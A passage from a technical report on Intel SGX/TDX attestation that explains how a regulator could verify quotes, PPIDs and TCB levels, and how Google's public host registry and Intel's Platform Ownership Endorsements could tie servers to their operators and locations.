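The entries for a new processor apply only if the patch level stays the same. The table also omits a change of registration authority. Intel's design lets the owner register a server with a service other than Intel's, but only while SGX is switched off. The server then deletes its key blobs and starts again with new platform keys. Johnson and colleagues allow only one such service at a time, because the service obtains the platform's root keys. A server registered elsewhere would presumably have no certificate chain ending at Intel's root, so a regulator that requires that root would reject its quotes.

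### TCB recovery

Intel aims to carry out a TCB recovery about twice a year. Suppose the two-socket server gets a BIOS update containing microcode with a higher security version. At the next boot, the BIOS detects that the key blobs have no platform key for that version. The processors generate one at random, add it to the blobs and produce a new manifest. The operator sends the manifest to Intel and then downloads certificates for the new PCK.

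Unlike with an older single-package server, Intel cannot compute the new public key in advance, because the new platform key is random and did not exist before the update. At first boot, the processors generate keys for the current version and all lower ones, so the original manifest is enough only for those versions.

If the operator does not send the new manifest, the PCS returns "Not available" instead of the new certificate. The server can still produce quotes with an older PCK, so a missing manifest is another reason an up-to-date server may present an old certificate.

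### Replacing a processor

When one of the two processors breaks, the operator can replace it and keep the server's existing identity through a procedure Intel calls Add Package. The BIOS detects a processor without a matching key blob, switches SGX off and prepares a request that identifies the new processor. Intel's service checks that the processor has an unrevoked registration certificate and is compatible with the existing platform, then returns a signed membership certificate. After a reboot, the original processor verifies this certificate and shares the platform keys with the new one.

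Unlike initial registration, Add Package requires a subscription key. It works poorly for offline data centers because the server has to receive Intel's response before SGX will work again. If an operator turns Add Package off in the BIOS, the processors generate new platform keys and the server gets a new PPID.

An operator could use Add Package to replace one processor in March and the other in June. The server would keep the same PPID even though neither original processor remained. For such a server, the PPID identifies a set of keys that Intel has approved certain processors to hold, so a regulator should not treat it as a chip's serial number.

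### What a factory reset allows

An SGX factory reset is a BIOS setting that deletes the key blobs. At the next boot the processors generate new platform keys, and the server needs a new registration, as if it were new. Intel's *Overview* of multi-package registration describes this as useful for recycling a machine. It says the same processors can go through the process more than once, and Intel mentions no limit on how often.

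After the reset, enclaves can no longer decrypt data that they stored under the old keys. This would matter little to an operator whose enclaves store nothing important. The QE-ID would presumably change too, since the quoting enclave derives it from the same kind of key, and the operator's cache would then treat the server as a new machine.

Intel also lets owners back up their key blobs, in case someone erases the flash or resets SGX. The owner has to enable this in the BIOS and can write the blobs back only while SGX is off. An operator could use the backup to give one server two identities. It would register the server, save the blobs, reset the keys and register again under a new PPID. It could later bring back the first PPID by restoring the old blobs. Intel does not describe this use, and does not say that it revokes the old certificates after a reset.

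The server could use only one of these identities at a time, because switching requires a reboot. A regulator that collected quotes over several weeks might still count it as two servers. Requesting quotes from every listed server within a few minutes would make it much harder to present one server as two.

Giving two servers the same PPID should be harder. Each key blob works only on the processor that encrypted it, so copying the flash contents to a server with different processors would not duplicate the PPID. But each of the two original processors has its own blob containing the same platform keys. Johnson and colleagues require that a processor moved to another server stop using the old keys, and the BIOS and microcode check that the blobs match the platform. Intel does not explain whether these checks would stop an operator who moved one processor and a copy of its blob to a second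 motherboard. It also does not say whether the PPID stays the same if both processors and their blobs move to a new motherboard together. A regulator would need Intel to answer both questions before relying on PPIDs to count servers.

A regulator that sees only certificates cannot tell a reset server from a new one of the same model. Intel receives more information, because each new manifest carries signatures that the service matches to certificates for the individual processors. A reset does not change the hardware keys that produce those signatures. With direct registration, Intel also stores the manifests, so it should be able to find two PPIDs that belong to the same pair of processors. A government may not be able to obtain those records.

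## Checking a TDX quote step by step

Suppose a regulator wants a TDX quote from server A, the two-socket machine whose PPID begins with 7A3E. The regulator sends a random number to software in a trust domain on A. That software requests a report containing the number, the quoting enclave signs the report, and the regulator gets back a quote of a few kilobytes.

The regulator needs the operator's cooperation to obtain a quote. Enclaves cannot run inside a trust domain, so the quoting enclave runs elsewhere on the server. Intel's manual for its TDX quote libraries (Intel, 2023) makes the platform's owner responsible for running the quoting enclave and connecting trust domains to it. The regulator can then check the quote without the operator's help, on a computer that has neither SGX nor TDX.

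### The parts of the quote

The table shows version 4 of the format, as Intel (2023) describes it in an appendix to the manual.

| Part | Size in bytes | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Header | 48 | Format version, key type, SGX or TDX, vendor of the quoting enclave, QE-ID |
| Trust domain report | 584 | Measurements, version numbers, settings and REPORTDATA |
| Quote signature | 64 | The attestation key's signature on the header and the report |
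| Attestation public key | 64 | The key for checking the quote signature |
| QE report | 384 | The processor's description of the quoting enclave, with a hash of the attestation key |
| QE report signature | 64 | The PCK's signature on the QE report |
| QE authentication data | Variable | Optional data that the quoting enclave adds |
| Certification data | Variable | Usually the PCK certificate and the two certificates above it |

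The fixed parts and the length fields between them take up 1,226 bytes. Most of the rest is certificates.

The trust domain report contains several measurements, each a 48-byte hash. MRSEAM is the hash of the TDX module, and MRTD is the hash of what the trust domain contained when it started. Software can add to four more hashes, RTMR0 to RTMR3, while the trust domain runs. By convention, the virtual firmware updates RTMR0 and RTMR1, while the operating system and the programs running on it update RTMR2 and RTMR3.

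The MR_OWNER field refers to the owner of the trust domain, not the owner of the server. Whoever creates the trust domain chooses the value, and Intel's verification software does not check it, so a regulator cannot rely on it to identify a server.

REPORTDATA is 64 bytes that the software in the trust domain can fill with anything it likes. The regulator's random number goes here.

Version 5 of the format also supports TDX 1.5, which can replace the TDX module while trust domains keep running. For TDX 1.5, the report contains two sets of TDX version numbers, one from when the trust domain started and one from the time of the quote.

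### What the certification data reveals

The regulator needs the PCK certificate to check the PCK's signature. Intel defines seven types of certification data, and some only help the verifier find the certificate.

| Type | Contents | What the verifier learns about the server |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plaintext PPID, patch level and PCE-ID | Its PPID, but not its public key |
| 2 | The same, with the PPID encrypted under a 2,048-bit key | Its patch level and PCE-ID |
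| 3 | The same, with the PPID encrypted under a 3,072-bit key | Its patch level and PCE-ID |
| 4 | The PCK certificate alone | Its PPID and public key |
| 5 | The PCK certificate and the rest of its chain | Its PPID and public key, with Intel's signatures on them |
| 6 | The QE report and its signature, with another type nested inside | Depends on the nested type |
| 7 | The platform manifest | Nothing directly, since Intel's tools do not yet support this type |

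A normal TDX quote uses type 6 with type 5 inside it. Intel's verification library accepts only quotes with the full chain, so a verifier that receives another type has to find the certificate and write some of the verification software itself. For type 3, Intel's certificate service can supply the certificate if Intel has the server's keys. The service currently accepts only PPIDs encrypted under a 3,072-bit key, so it probably cannot help with type 2.

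Encrypting the PPID does not make the server anonymous, because the regulator can still recognize it by the QE-ID in the header.

No signature in the quote covers the certification data. The attestation key signs the header and the trust domain report, and the PCK signs the QE report. An operator could therefore replace server A's certificate chain with server B's, or insert another server's PPID. The regulator would notice the swapped chain because B's public key would not verify A's signature on the QE report. The regulator cannot trust a plaintext PPID until it finds the matching certificate and uses it to check that signature.

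### Tracing the certificate to Intel

The regulator first checks the Platform CA's signature on the PCK certificate, then the root's signature on the Platform CA's certificate. The quote includes a copy of the root certificate, but the regulator has to compare it with a copy obtained from Intel beforehand. Otherwise the operator could make its own root, use it to certify invented servers and put Intel's name on every certificate.

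The regulator then checks two revocation lists. The root CA's list shows whether Intel has revoked the Platform CA's certificate, and the Platform CA's list shows whether Intel has revoked A's. These checks rule out servers that Intel has already banned, for example after someone stole their keys. To ban a server completely, Intel presumably has to list the server's certificates for every patch level.

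An operator who supplies the revocation lists could choose an old edition from before the ban. Each list has an edition number, so the regulator can record the highest number it has seen and reject anything lower.

### Tracing the signatures to the trust domain

Next, the regulator uses the public key in A's certificate to check the signature on the QE report. Only the provisioning certification enclave can obtain the PCK from the processor, so a valid signature shows that this enclave signed the QE report on a server with A's keys. Someone with only a copy of A's certificate could not produce the signature.

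But a cheat could take a genuine QE report and signature from one of A's old quotes and attach a different attestation key. To prevent this, the QE report contains a 64-byte data field with the value

SHA-256(*K* ‖ *D*) followed by 32 zero bytes,

where *K* is the attestation public key, *D* is the optional authentication data, and ‖ means that one follows the other. The regulator computes the hash from the *K* and *D* in the quote. If someone has replaced the key, the result does not match.

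The regulator can now use the attestation key to check the signature on the header and the trust domain report. A valid signature means that the measurements, version numbers, QE-ID and REPORTDATA have not changed since the quoting enclave signed them.

These signatures can be made at different times. The PCK may have certified the attestation key long before the quote was generated, and Intel warns that the QE report can show an older version of the quoting enclave than the one now running. The PCK's signature is therefore no evidence that the server still exists. Only the quote signature covers the regulator's random number.

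### Checking the quoting enclave

These checks would be useless if the quoting enclave signed whatever the operator gave it. Before signing a report, Intel's quoting enclave checks that it came from a trust domain on the same server. However, Intel also lets the owner of an attestation system use another developer's quoting enclave, which might not check reports as thoroughly.

The regulator therefore compares the QE report with the QE identity, Intel's signed and published description of the genuine enclave. The product number and the hash of the enclave signer's key must match exactly. The enclave's settings must also match, except for bits that Intel tells verifiers to ignore.

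The regulator then looks up the enclave's security version. In Intel's published sample data for its certificate service, version 6 of the SGX quoting enclave is up to date, and versions 5, 4, 2 and 1 are out of date. An old version may have a known flaw that lets an attacker misuse the attestation key.

### Matching the TCB level

The regulator also has to find out whether the server has the right security patches. For each processor model, Intel publishes TCB Info, a signed list of patch levels that starts with the newest. Every level has a set of minimum version numbers and a status. Intel's documentation gives the following procedure for TDX:

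1. Read the FMSPC in the PCK certificate and get the TDX TCB Info for that model.
2. At the newest level, check that each of the 16 component versions in the certificate is at least as high as the level's minimum.
3. Check the certificate's PCESVN in the same way.
4. Check the 16 TDX version numbers in the trust domain report in the same way.
5. If the server meets every minimum, take the level's status and stop. Otherwise, repeat the comparison with the next level.
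6. If the server meets none of the levels, treat its TCB level as unsupported.

A single low number is enough to fail a level, even if the server exceeds every other minimum.

If the TDX module's major version is 1 or higher, the regulator leaves its major and minor versions out of step 4 and looks up the module in a separate list in the TCB Info. The module gets its own status from the first entry whose minimum it meets.

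Suppose it is December and server A still uses its June certificate. Its first four component versions are 8, 8, 3 and 3, and its PCESVN is 13. It has an older TDX module, with major version 0 and security version 4. The regulator has downloaded this TCB Info, which is invented and leaves out numbers that make no difference:

| Level | First four components | PCESVN | TDX module | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
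| November this year | 9, 9, 3, 3 | 13 | 5 | UpToDate |
| May this year | 8, 8, 3, 3 | 13 | 5 | OutOfDate |
| November last year | 7, 7, 3, 3 | 13 | 4 | OutOfDate |

Server A fails this November's level because its first component is at 8 and the minimum is 9. It meets May's minimums for the certificate but fails that level because its TDX module is at 4 and the minimum is 5. It meets every minimum for last November's level, so the result is OutOfDate.

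Installing the new TDX module would move A up to May's level, which is also OutOfDate. To reach UpToDate, the operator would also have to install November's microcode, send Intel the server's new manifest and switch to a new PCK certificate, because the procedure takes most of the version numbers from the certificate.

The result also depends on which edition of the TCB Info the regulator requests. Intel usually publishes an "early" edition on the day it discloses a vulnerability, and the "standard" edition, which is the default, commonly follows 12 months later. The table above represents the early edition. In the same December, the standard edition would probably start with last November's level and mark it UpToDate. Server A meets that level, so the same quote would pass.

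This gives operators time to install patches, but it also lets two honest verifiers reach different results for the same server. A regulator would have to state in its rules which edition it uses. It could also specify an edition by number, since Intel raises the number with every update and lets verifiers request any edition from the current standard one to the current early one.

### What the statuses mean

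Intel's verification library combines the results of its checks into one status. The library's status names differ slightly from those in the TCB Info. The table uses the TCB Info names where possible.

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| UpToDate | The server has the latest security patches |
| SWHardeningNeeded | The patches are current, but the software in the trust domain must protect itself against certain vulnerabilities |
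| ConfigurationNeeded | The patches are current, but a hardware setting may leave the server vulnerable |
| ConfigurationAndSWHardeningNeeded | Both of these problems apply |
| OutOfDate | The server lacks some patches |
| OutOfDateConfigurationNeeded | The server lacks some patches and may also have an unsafe setting |
| TD relaunch advised | The server has the latest patches, but the trust domain started before the operator installed some of them |
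| TD relaunch advised, configuration needed | The same, with a possibly unsafe setting |
| Revoked | The server is not trustworthy, or Intel has revoked its key |
| Invalid signature | The signature on the quote is wrong |
| Unspecified | The check failed for another reason |

Intel treats the last three as final, so a verifier should reject the quote. For the others, Intel says that verifiers may decide for themselves. Under Intel's strictest policy, a verifier accepts only UpToDate, and only if none of the data from Intel has expired. A more lenient verifier might also accept, for example, a server that lacks only the patches for very minor vulnerabilities.

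The manual suggests a few looser policies for verifiers, such as giving operators a grace period after each new patch level or requiring the patch for one particular vulnerability. Each level has a date for this purpose. If that date is on or after a security advisory's publication date, a server at that level has the patch for that advisory and all earlier ones.

For a registry of servers, Intel's UpToDate requirement may be stricter than necessary. Rejecting every OutOfDate quote would remove many real servers from the count. But missing patches can make it easier for an attacker to steal the keys the registry relies on. A regulator could record an out-of-date server as present and give the operator a deadline to update it.

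### The random number and the expected software

Intel's library does not compare the contents of the trust domain report with the values the regulator expects, so the regulator has to do that itself, starting with the random number in REPORTDATA.

If the regulator did not check each quote for a new random number, an operator could save a quote from server A, sell the server and send the same quote every month. The certificate and signatures would still be valid. The operator cannot put a new number into the old quote without invalidating its signature. To produce a valid quote containing that number, the operator would need access to a machine with a working attestation key that A's PCK had certified.

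Server A could now belong to someone else. If the buyer agreed to help, the operator could forward the regulator's number to A at its new location and pass A's quote back. Forwarding the number to server B would not work, because B's quote would come with B's certificate and PPID.

If the regulator wants to keep communicating with the trust domain, the trust domain can create a key pair and put a hash of the public key in REPORTDATA too. REPORTDATA has room for a 32-byte hash alongside a 32-byte random number. The regulator can then encrypt its connection to that trust domain, so that whoever forwards the messages can't read or change them.

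A regulator that only wants to recognize a server does not need to know what software the trust domain is running. To confirm that A runs a certain monitoring program, it has to compare the quote's MRTD and four RTMR values with known good ones. Intel cannot supply all of these, and refers verifiers to the developer of the virtual firmware for RTMR0 and RTMR1, the operating system vendor for RTMR2 and the owner of the workload for RTMR3.

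The regulator should also check that the debug flag is off. When it is on, the hypervisor can read the trust domain's memory and processor state, and Intel tells verifiers not to trust the domain. Without this check, an operator could start the approved monitoring program in debug mode, get a quote with the correct measurements, and then read the program's secrets.

### Which data comes from Intel

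Besides the quote and a trusted copy of the root certificate, the regulator needs four kinds of data, which Intel calls verification collateral:

| Data | What the regulator specifies in its request |
|---|---|
| TCB Info | SGX or TDX, and the FMSPC |
| QE identity | SGX or TDX |
| Revocation list for PCK certificates | Processor CA or Platform CA |
| Root CA's revocation list | Nothing |

None of these requests identifies a server, and all servers of the same model use the same data, so Intel does not learn which machine the regulator is checking. The regulator can download the data once and use it to verify thousands of quotes offline.

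The regulator could even get the data from the operator. Intel signs all of it, so the operator could not, for example, change an old patch level's status to UpToDate. The regulator also has to check these signatures and make sure that Intel has not revoked the certificates behind them.

Under the 30-day limit in Intel's setup guide, a server that Intel bans today could keep passing the check for up to a month unless the regulator fetches a new revocation list sooner.

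The root CA's list seems to last longer. The setup guide prints an encoded sample, valid from April 3, 2023 to April 2, 2024. That list is empty, meaning that Intel had not revoked any certificate issued directly by the root. If Intel revoked an intermediate CA, a verifier who waited for the old list to expire might not find out for months.

The verifier also needs a reliable clock. Intel's library takes the current date from the program that calls it. Expired data does not by itself cause an error, and the library reports the expiration separately, so a careless program could ignore it. A verifier without a clock can check the edition numbers of the TCB Info and revocation lists instead.

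Intel also offers a way to run the checks inside an SGX enclave, called the quote verification enclave. This is useful when the verifier does not trust the operating system of the machine running the checks. The enclave returns its result in a form that another enclave on the same machine can authenticate. A regulator using its own computer would gain little from this.

A regulator can also check quotes without Intel's software. The open-source Rust library *tdx-quote 0.0.5* implements the format in Intel's manual and can check version 4 and 5 quotes and their PCK certificates. According to its documentation, the library is at an early stage and nobody has audited it. A regulator would need to keep its optional test mode off, because that mode creates mock quotes and accepts them as valid.

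### What formal analysis has proved

A protocol can fail because of how its messages fit together, even if every signature is secure. In *Formal Foundations for Intel SGX Data Center Attestation Primitives*, Sardar, Faqeh and Fetzer looked for such failures in DCAP. They modeled the protocol mathematically and used software to check whether an attacker could break its security goals.

Sardar and colleagues modeled a Dolev-Yao attacker, who controls the whole network and can read, block, replay and alter any message, but cannot forge a signature or decrypt anything without the key. They found that DCAP keeps secrets confidential and protects the integrity of data against this attacker. The result applies to verification outside Intel's quote verification enclave, as a regulator would probably do.

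The proof assumes that enclaves have no vulnerabilities and that nobody uses side channels, which reveal secrets through effects such as timing or power use. These assumptions are harder for a regulator to accept than for most cloud customers, because the operator under inspection has physical access to the server and may have a reason to attack it. The proof also covers only the design, so a mistake in Intel's code could still introduce a vulnerability.

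While building the model, Sardar and colleagues found many inconsistencies in existing descriptions of DCAP. Intel's 2023 TDX manual is also inconsistent. One glossary entry says the QE report contains a hash of the private part of the attestation key, while other passages correctly say the public part. An engineer would probably notice this mistake, but subtler ones could end up in a product.

*Demystifying Attestation in Intel Trust Domain Extensions via Formal Verification* extended this work to TDX after Intel asked researchers for feedback on the new technology. It describes TDX attestation in the language of ProVerif, a tool that analyzes security protocols automatically. The process revealed several discrepancies in Intel's specifications that could have led to flaws in the design or the code.

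A later analysis, Sardar's *Formal Specification and Verification of Architecturally-defined Attestation Mechanisms*, was less favorable to Intel. It covers TDX and a similar technology from the chip designer Arm, and models both the attestation protocol and the provisioning and initialization that come before it. With initialization included, TDX no longer guaranteed integrity, freshness or secrecy if a user trusted only the components on Intel's list, so TDX users have to trust more than Intel says they do. A model of the attestation protocol alone could not have revealed this. Researchers at Intel are among those now using Sardar's models for further analysis.

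Sardar (2024) opened a talk on this work with the problem of "ad-hoc and unverified designs" in attestation. Each analysis came after Intel had published the design, which supports that complaint.

In *A Case Study in Firmware Verification*, Beyer, Chien and colleagues (2026) applied six automatic analysis tools for C programs to the TDX module's code. The regulator relies on this module to collect the measurements in the trust domain report. Firmware is difficult to study this way because it depends closely on the hardware and little of it is open source.

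In February 2026, Intel published a specification for an extension that adds quoting functions to the TDX module. Sardar's analyses of DCAP and TDX predate this extension, so their results may not apply to quotes produced with it.

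## Google's public registry of host machines

After checking a quote from server A, a regulator knows the server's PPID but not who runs the server or where it is. Google now lets anyone look this up for some of the servers in its data centers. Its confidential host registry, public since 2026, contains records, filed by PPID, about the physical machines (hosts) that run its TDX virtual machines.

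### Google's worked example

Google's tutorial *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* takes customers through the check on a small virtual machine (VM). They create the VM in us-central1-c, a zone within Google's us-central1 region.

The customer generates a 64-byte random number and requests a quote that contains it. One program checks the quote against Intel's certificates and revocation lists. A second checks that the MRTD measurement matches firmware Google has endorsed. These checks do not show that the host belongs to Google, because anyone with a copy of the firmware could presumably load it on their own TDX server.

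A third program, gceprovenance, looks up the host. It reads the PPID from the PCK certificate as 32 hexadecimal characters and downloads the record for that PPID from a public storage folder named confidential-host-registry. The sample record has two fields:

```
{
  "zone": "us-central1",
  "timestamp": "2026-02-17T11:25:12Z"
}
```

The PPID printed in the tutorial is 0123456789abcdef written twice, which is clearly a placeholder, so readers cannot repeat this lookup.

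According to Google, the first field is the region or zone where the host is physically located. The sample lists only the region, although the customer had chosen zone c. Google offers TDX in at least four zones of us-central1, so an inspector would not know from a record like this which building to visit.

The timestamp shows when Google last provisioned and verified the host's attestation certificates. According to Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview*, the host extracts evidence of its identity from the processor, presents it to Google's own cache of Intel certificates, then saves its certificates to disk and shares them with its VMs. Google therefore already handles identity data for every TDX host, and the registry makes a small part of it public.

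The timestamp does not show when the server arrived or when anyone last confirmed its location. The sample date is a week after Google Cloud announced a vulnerability in TDX firmware in its *release notes*. Google does not connect the two, but a patch for such a flaw can require new certificates. Since Intel aims for about two TCB recoveries a year, a regulator should ask about any record more than a year old. The host might lack patches, or Google might have retired it without removing the record.

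### Tying the quote to one virtual machine

The PPID identifies the host, which may run VMs for many customers. Google uses a second check to show which VM produced the quote.

When Google's software creates a TDX VM, it puts a hash in MR_OWNER, the field that the trust domain's creator fills in. The hash is the SHA-384 of a short JSON text containing the VM's instance ID, the customer's project number and the zone. The gceprovenance program recomputes the hash and compares the two. Google calls this PZID binding.

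The check prevents an attacker from passing off one VM's quote as another's. Suppose a bank's customer wants to verify the bank's VM before sending it data. An attacker rents a VM from Google with the same firmware and operating system, intercepts the customer's random number, and passes it to the rented VM. The rented VM returns a quote with valid signatures, the right random number and the expected measurements. The registry also lists its host, because the VM is in a Google data center. But MR_OWNER contains the hash for the attacker's project and instance, so the check fails.

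To make this comparison, the customer must already know the bank's project number, zone and instance ID. In the tutorial, gceprovenance runs on the VM it is checking and gets these values from Google's metadata server, which gives each VM information about itself. That is fine for a demonstration, but a remote verifier should run the program on its own computer and get the expected values from a source it trusts, because the hashes would match if the attacker could supply those values.

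The binding also depends on the host lookup. The three values are not secret, so someone running their own TDX server could copy another VM's hash into MR_OWNER. The hash is useful only if Google's software created the trust domain, and a matching registry record is evidence that it did.

There may be an exception. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* reports that Google also rents out whole TDX servers (bare-metal servers), on which the customer can run the software that creates trust domains. That customer could choose the contents of MR_OWNER. Google does not say whether the registry includes these servers. If it does, the customer might be able to pass both checks with another VM's hash.

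Google cannot move a running TDX VM to another host, so the PPID in the VM's quotes should stay the same until the VM stops. After a restart, the VM could be on a different host with a different PPID.

### When it opened and what it covers

Google probably opened the registry to the public in the summer of 2026, though it does not seem to have announced a date. Its release notes for confidential VMs have no entry for the registry up to September 2, 2026. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026), which summarized Google's new confidential computing features on June 23, did not mention it. By late August, the blockchain company Flashbots described the check as something Google had "recently started offering". The February date in the sample record is when Google provisioned a host's certificates, and the record may not have been public then.

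Google also does not list the machine types that the registry covers. The tutorial uses a c3-standard-4 machine. Since the check needs a TDX quote, it can work only on the machine types that Google Cloud's *Supported configurations* lists for TDX. The table combines that list with dates from the release notes.

| Machine type | Intel processor | TDX availability | Zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| c3-standard | Sapphire Rapids | General since September 2024 | 21 |
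| c3-standard with local SSD | Sapphire Rapids | General since September 2026 | 12 |
| c4-standard | Granite Rapids | Preview since July 2026 | 14 |
| a3-highgpu-1g, with one NVIDIA H100 GPU | Sapphire Rapids | General since July 2025 | 3 |

Only the last of these has a GPU, and Google does not let customers join these GPU machines into the clusters that companies need to train large AI models. Google's other confidential GPU machine, the G4, has an AMD processor and therefore no PCK certificate. Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, do not work with confidential VMs. A regulator therefore could not use this check on most of the machines that matter for AI training.

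Google also has TDX hosts that ordinary customers cannot rent. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes running the company's AI services on Google Cloud systems with TDX and NVIDIA GPUs. Google does not say whether those hosts are in the registry.

### Unsigned records, found one at a time

Google signs its firmware endorsements, and the tutorial shows how to check the signature with a certificate from Google. The tutorial describes no signature for the host records, and the sample record contains none. To know that a record is genuine, a verifier has to rely on the encrypted connection to Google's storage service. The verifier also has to check the folder name in the address, because Google's customers can publish their own files through the same service.

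A saved copy of the record is therefore poor evidence. An operator could change the region in a text editor or, because the sample record does not contain the PPID, give a regulator the record for a different server. A regulator has to download the record directly from Google, and in a later dispute it would have only its own account of what Google's server sent.

Google describes nothing that would stop it from changing or deleting a record unnoticed, or from sending different answers to different people. Apple records the Google hardware in its own fleet in an append-only ledger, which is a stronger method because Apple cannot remove old entries without detection.

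Google documents how to look up a record by PPID but offers no list of all the records. Its storage service can let the public read files without letting them list the files in a folder, and Google does not say whether the registry is set up this way. If it is, guessing PPIDs will not help, because there are 2<sup>128</sup> possible values. Even if Google had a million hosts and someone tried a billion random PPIDs per second, the first match would take about ten quadrillion years on average.

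A regulator could collect PPIDs by renting VMs, since each VM's quote contains the PPID of its host. Renting a few hundred in one region would give it a partial list of the hosts there. But Google chooses the host for each VM, and does not offer TDX on hosts reserved for a single customer. The regulator would never see a host that Google keeps for its own work. Attackers could collect PPIDs the same way to look for a victim's host, which is the risk that Chen and colleagues raised.

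A lookup also lets Google see the server's PPID and the network address the request came from. It has to specify one server, unlike a request for Intel's verification data.

### Why Flashbots adopted it

Flashbots builds trading infrastructure for the Ethereum blockchain and runs several of its services in TDX VMs. In one, traders upload trading programs that they want to keep secret from competitors and from Flashbots. Even with a valid quote, the server could be in a Flashbots office, where Flashbots could attach a device to the memory bus and try to extract secrets. Makers of this technology generally do not promise to stop such an attack.

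People who rent a machine directly from Google already know who runs it. The traders deal with Flashbots rather than Google, so they need other evidence that Google runs the server. A regulator inspecting one of Google's tenants would need similar evidence.

Flashbots has added the lookup to its attestation verification library, so users can now check whether a Flashbots service runs in a Google data center. Once the program has read the PPID from the certificate, the lookup takes one web request.

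Flashbots' main reservation is that the scheme works only for Google. It would prefer Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements, with which any hosting provider could issue signed statements of who owns a server, but it adopted Google's check because that is available now. In *Mind the Gap*, Flashbots criticizes earlier provider-specific schemes because verifiers have to learn each company's format and trust its certificates. Flashbots also wants to run its services on several providers, and Google's registry covers only one of them.

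A regulator would have the same difficulty with a data center that uses servers from several companies. Still, Google's registry already lets outsiders use the PPID, which was meant to help Intel issue certificates, to find a particular server's operator and approximate location. Another cloud company could publish the same kind of record without any change to Intel's hardware.

### What depends on Google's word

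Intel's signatures tie the quote, including its MR_OWNER value, to the PPID. Only Google vouches that it operates the host, that the host is in the stated region and that the timestamp is right. If Google listed a server located in the Netherlands under us-central1, every signature would still be valid. The zone in the MR_OWNER hash has the same weakness, because Google's software puts it there.

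Flashbots' *Cloud Runtime Assurance & TEE Attestations* describes an earlier version of this idea, in which cloud providers keep lists of PPIDs. It notes the same problem, that users would have to trust the providers to supply correct lists.

This trade-off is reasonable for Flashbots because its users already have to trust Google to keep attackers away from the hardware, and they mainly want to rule out servers that belong to someone else. A regulator checking one of Google's tenants could accept Google's word for similar reasons. But if the regulator is checking Google itself, the registry is a statement by the company under inspection, so the regulator would need other evidence of location, such as a visit to the data center.

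When a lookup finds no record, the regulator learns only that Google does not list that PPID. The server may belong to another company, or it may be a Google host of a type that the registry leaves out. It could also have been listed under the PPID it had before an SGX factory reset. If a record present in March is missing in June, Google may have moved the server, sold it or just deleted the file.

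## Intel's signed statements of who owns a server

Google's registry covers only Google's own hosts, and a verifier has to look up each one with Google. Intel has designed a more general scheme in which a company signs a Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE), a statement that a particular server belongs to a named owner. Anyone who trusts the signer can check the statement without contacting the signer or Intel.

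Intel updated its white paper on the scheme, *Platform Ownership Endorsements for Confidential Computing*, in December 2025. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, by three Intel employees, Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), defines the file format. CoRIM is a general format for statements that a verifier compares with attestation evidence. It is being developed by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Bronk and colleagues published revision 01 of their document on July 23, 2026, as an Internet-Draft, a working paper that expires after six months. They submitted it independently rather than through an IETF working group, so the details may still change.

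### What an endorsement contains

Bronk and colleagues include a complete example for an imaginary cloud provider with the domain name csp.example.

| Part | Value in the example | What the verifier does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | The server's PIID | Compares it with the PIID in the server's evidence |
| Owner name | csp.example | Reports it to whoever requested the check |
| Validity window | June 2, 2026 to June 2, 2031 | Rejects the endorsement outside these dates |
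| Signer's name | csp.example | Reports it alongside the owner name |
| Certificate chain | Two certificates | Traces the signing key to an issuer it trusts |
| Refresh address | A web address containing the PIID | Can use it to get a newer endorsement |

The endorsement applies only to a server whose PIID exactly matches the one in the condition. The format allows PIIDs of 16 or 32 bytes, but Intel's current certificates use 16-byte PIIDs.

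The owner name should be a domain name that the owner controls, because domain names are unique worldwide and people can read them. A company without one can use another global identifier, such as a Legal Entity Identifier, a code that identifies companies in financial transactions. Bronk and colleagues advise against free-form names because several companies might share the same one.

Every endorsement needs a start date and an end date, but the format doesn't limit the time between them. Intel's tool for making endorsements makes that period five years unless the issuer changes it, and the example also uses five years.

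The certificate chain leads from the signing key to the issuer's own root, not to Intel's. It can also make the endorsement expire early. If the example's signing certificate expired on January 1, 2028, the endorsement would stop working that day, even though its own validity period runs until 2031. The issuer could fix this by getting a new certificate for the same key and attaching it to the old endorsement, because the endorsement's signature does not cover the certificate chain.

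The signature covers the refresh address, so nobody can redirect verifiers to another site without invalidating the signature. The address is optional, and verifiers do not have to use it. If a verifier uses it, the issuer can see which server the request is about, as Google can with its registry.

Each endorsement covers one platform, so a provider with 10,000 servers needs 10,000 files. Each file can have its own expiration date, and a customer who receives one file learns nothing about the provider's other machines. As with quotes, an operator could leave some servers out without the regulator noticing.

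### Matching an endorsement to a server

Suppose the company that runs server A, whose PIID begins with 19BD, sends a regulator a fresh quote and an endorsement. The regulator checks the quote as before and reads the PIID from the PCK certificate. It then checks the signature on the endorsement, using a chain that ends at an issuer it already trusts. If the date is within the validity window and the PIID in the endorsement matches the one in the PCK certificate, the regulator can attach the owner's name to server A.

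The regulator needs the fresh quote because anyone with a copy of A's endorsement could present it.

Flashbots reports that Intel designed endorsements to work alongside the existing attestation system for now, and that they could later be included in the quotes. Until they are, the regulator has to get each endorsement separately from the operator or the issuer.

Each endorsement is signed individually, unlike the records in Google's registry. A regulator can save the endorsement and later prove what the issuer signed, and an operator who edits the owner's name will invalidate the signature. But the signature does not show that the issuer told the truth.

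### Who counts as the owner

An endorsement identifies who controls a server, who may not be its legal owner. Intel says the purpose is to establish "who physically controls the hardware", while Bronk and colleagues define the owner as the organization that operationally controls the platform. In a shared data center, one company might run the building, a second might operate a server there, and a bank might own the server and lease it to the operator. A regulator that wanted to know who bought the server would need an issuer that used "owner" to mean the buyer.

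The issuer can also be a cloud provider, or a service that sets up servers for other companies, signing on the owner's behalf. This helps small owners that have no certificates of their own, but the verifier then has to consider two names, the owner's and the issuer's. The verification software must report the owner's name exactly as written, and the name must not affect whether the endorsement passes. Bronk and colleagues recommend that the software also report the issuer and let the verifier decide whether that issuer may sign for that owner.

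Intel does not sign endorsements of who owns a server. It knows which processors it made, but not necessarily who runs them after several sales. Leaving Intel out also lets any company issue endorsements without Intel's approval.

A dishonest company, or even someone with a server in a garage, could sign a correctly formatted endorsement that names Google as the server's owner. The only protection is that the verifier has no reason to trust the signer's root certificate.

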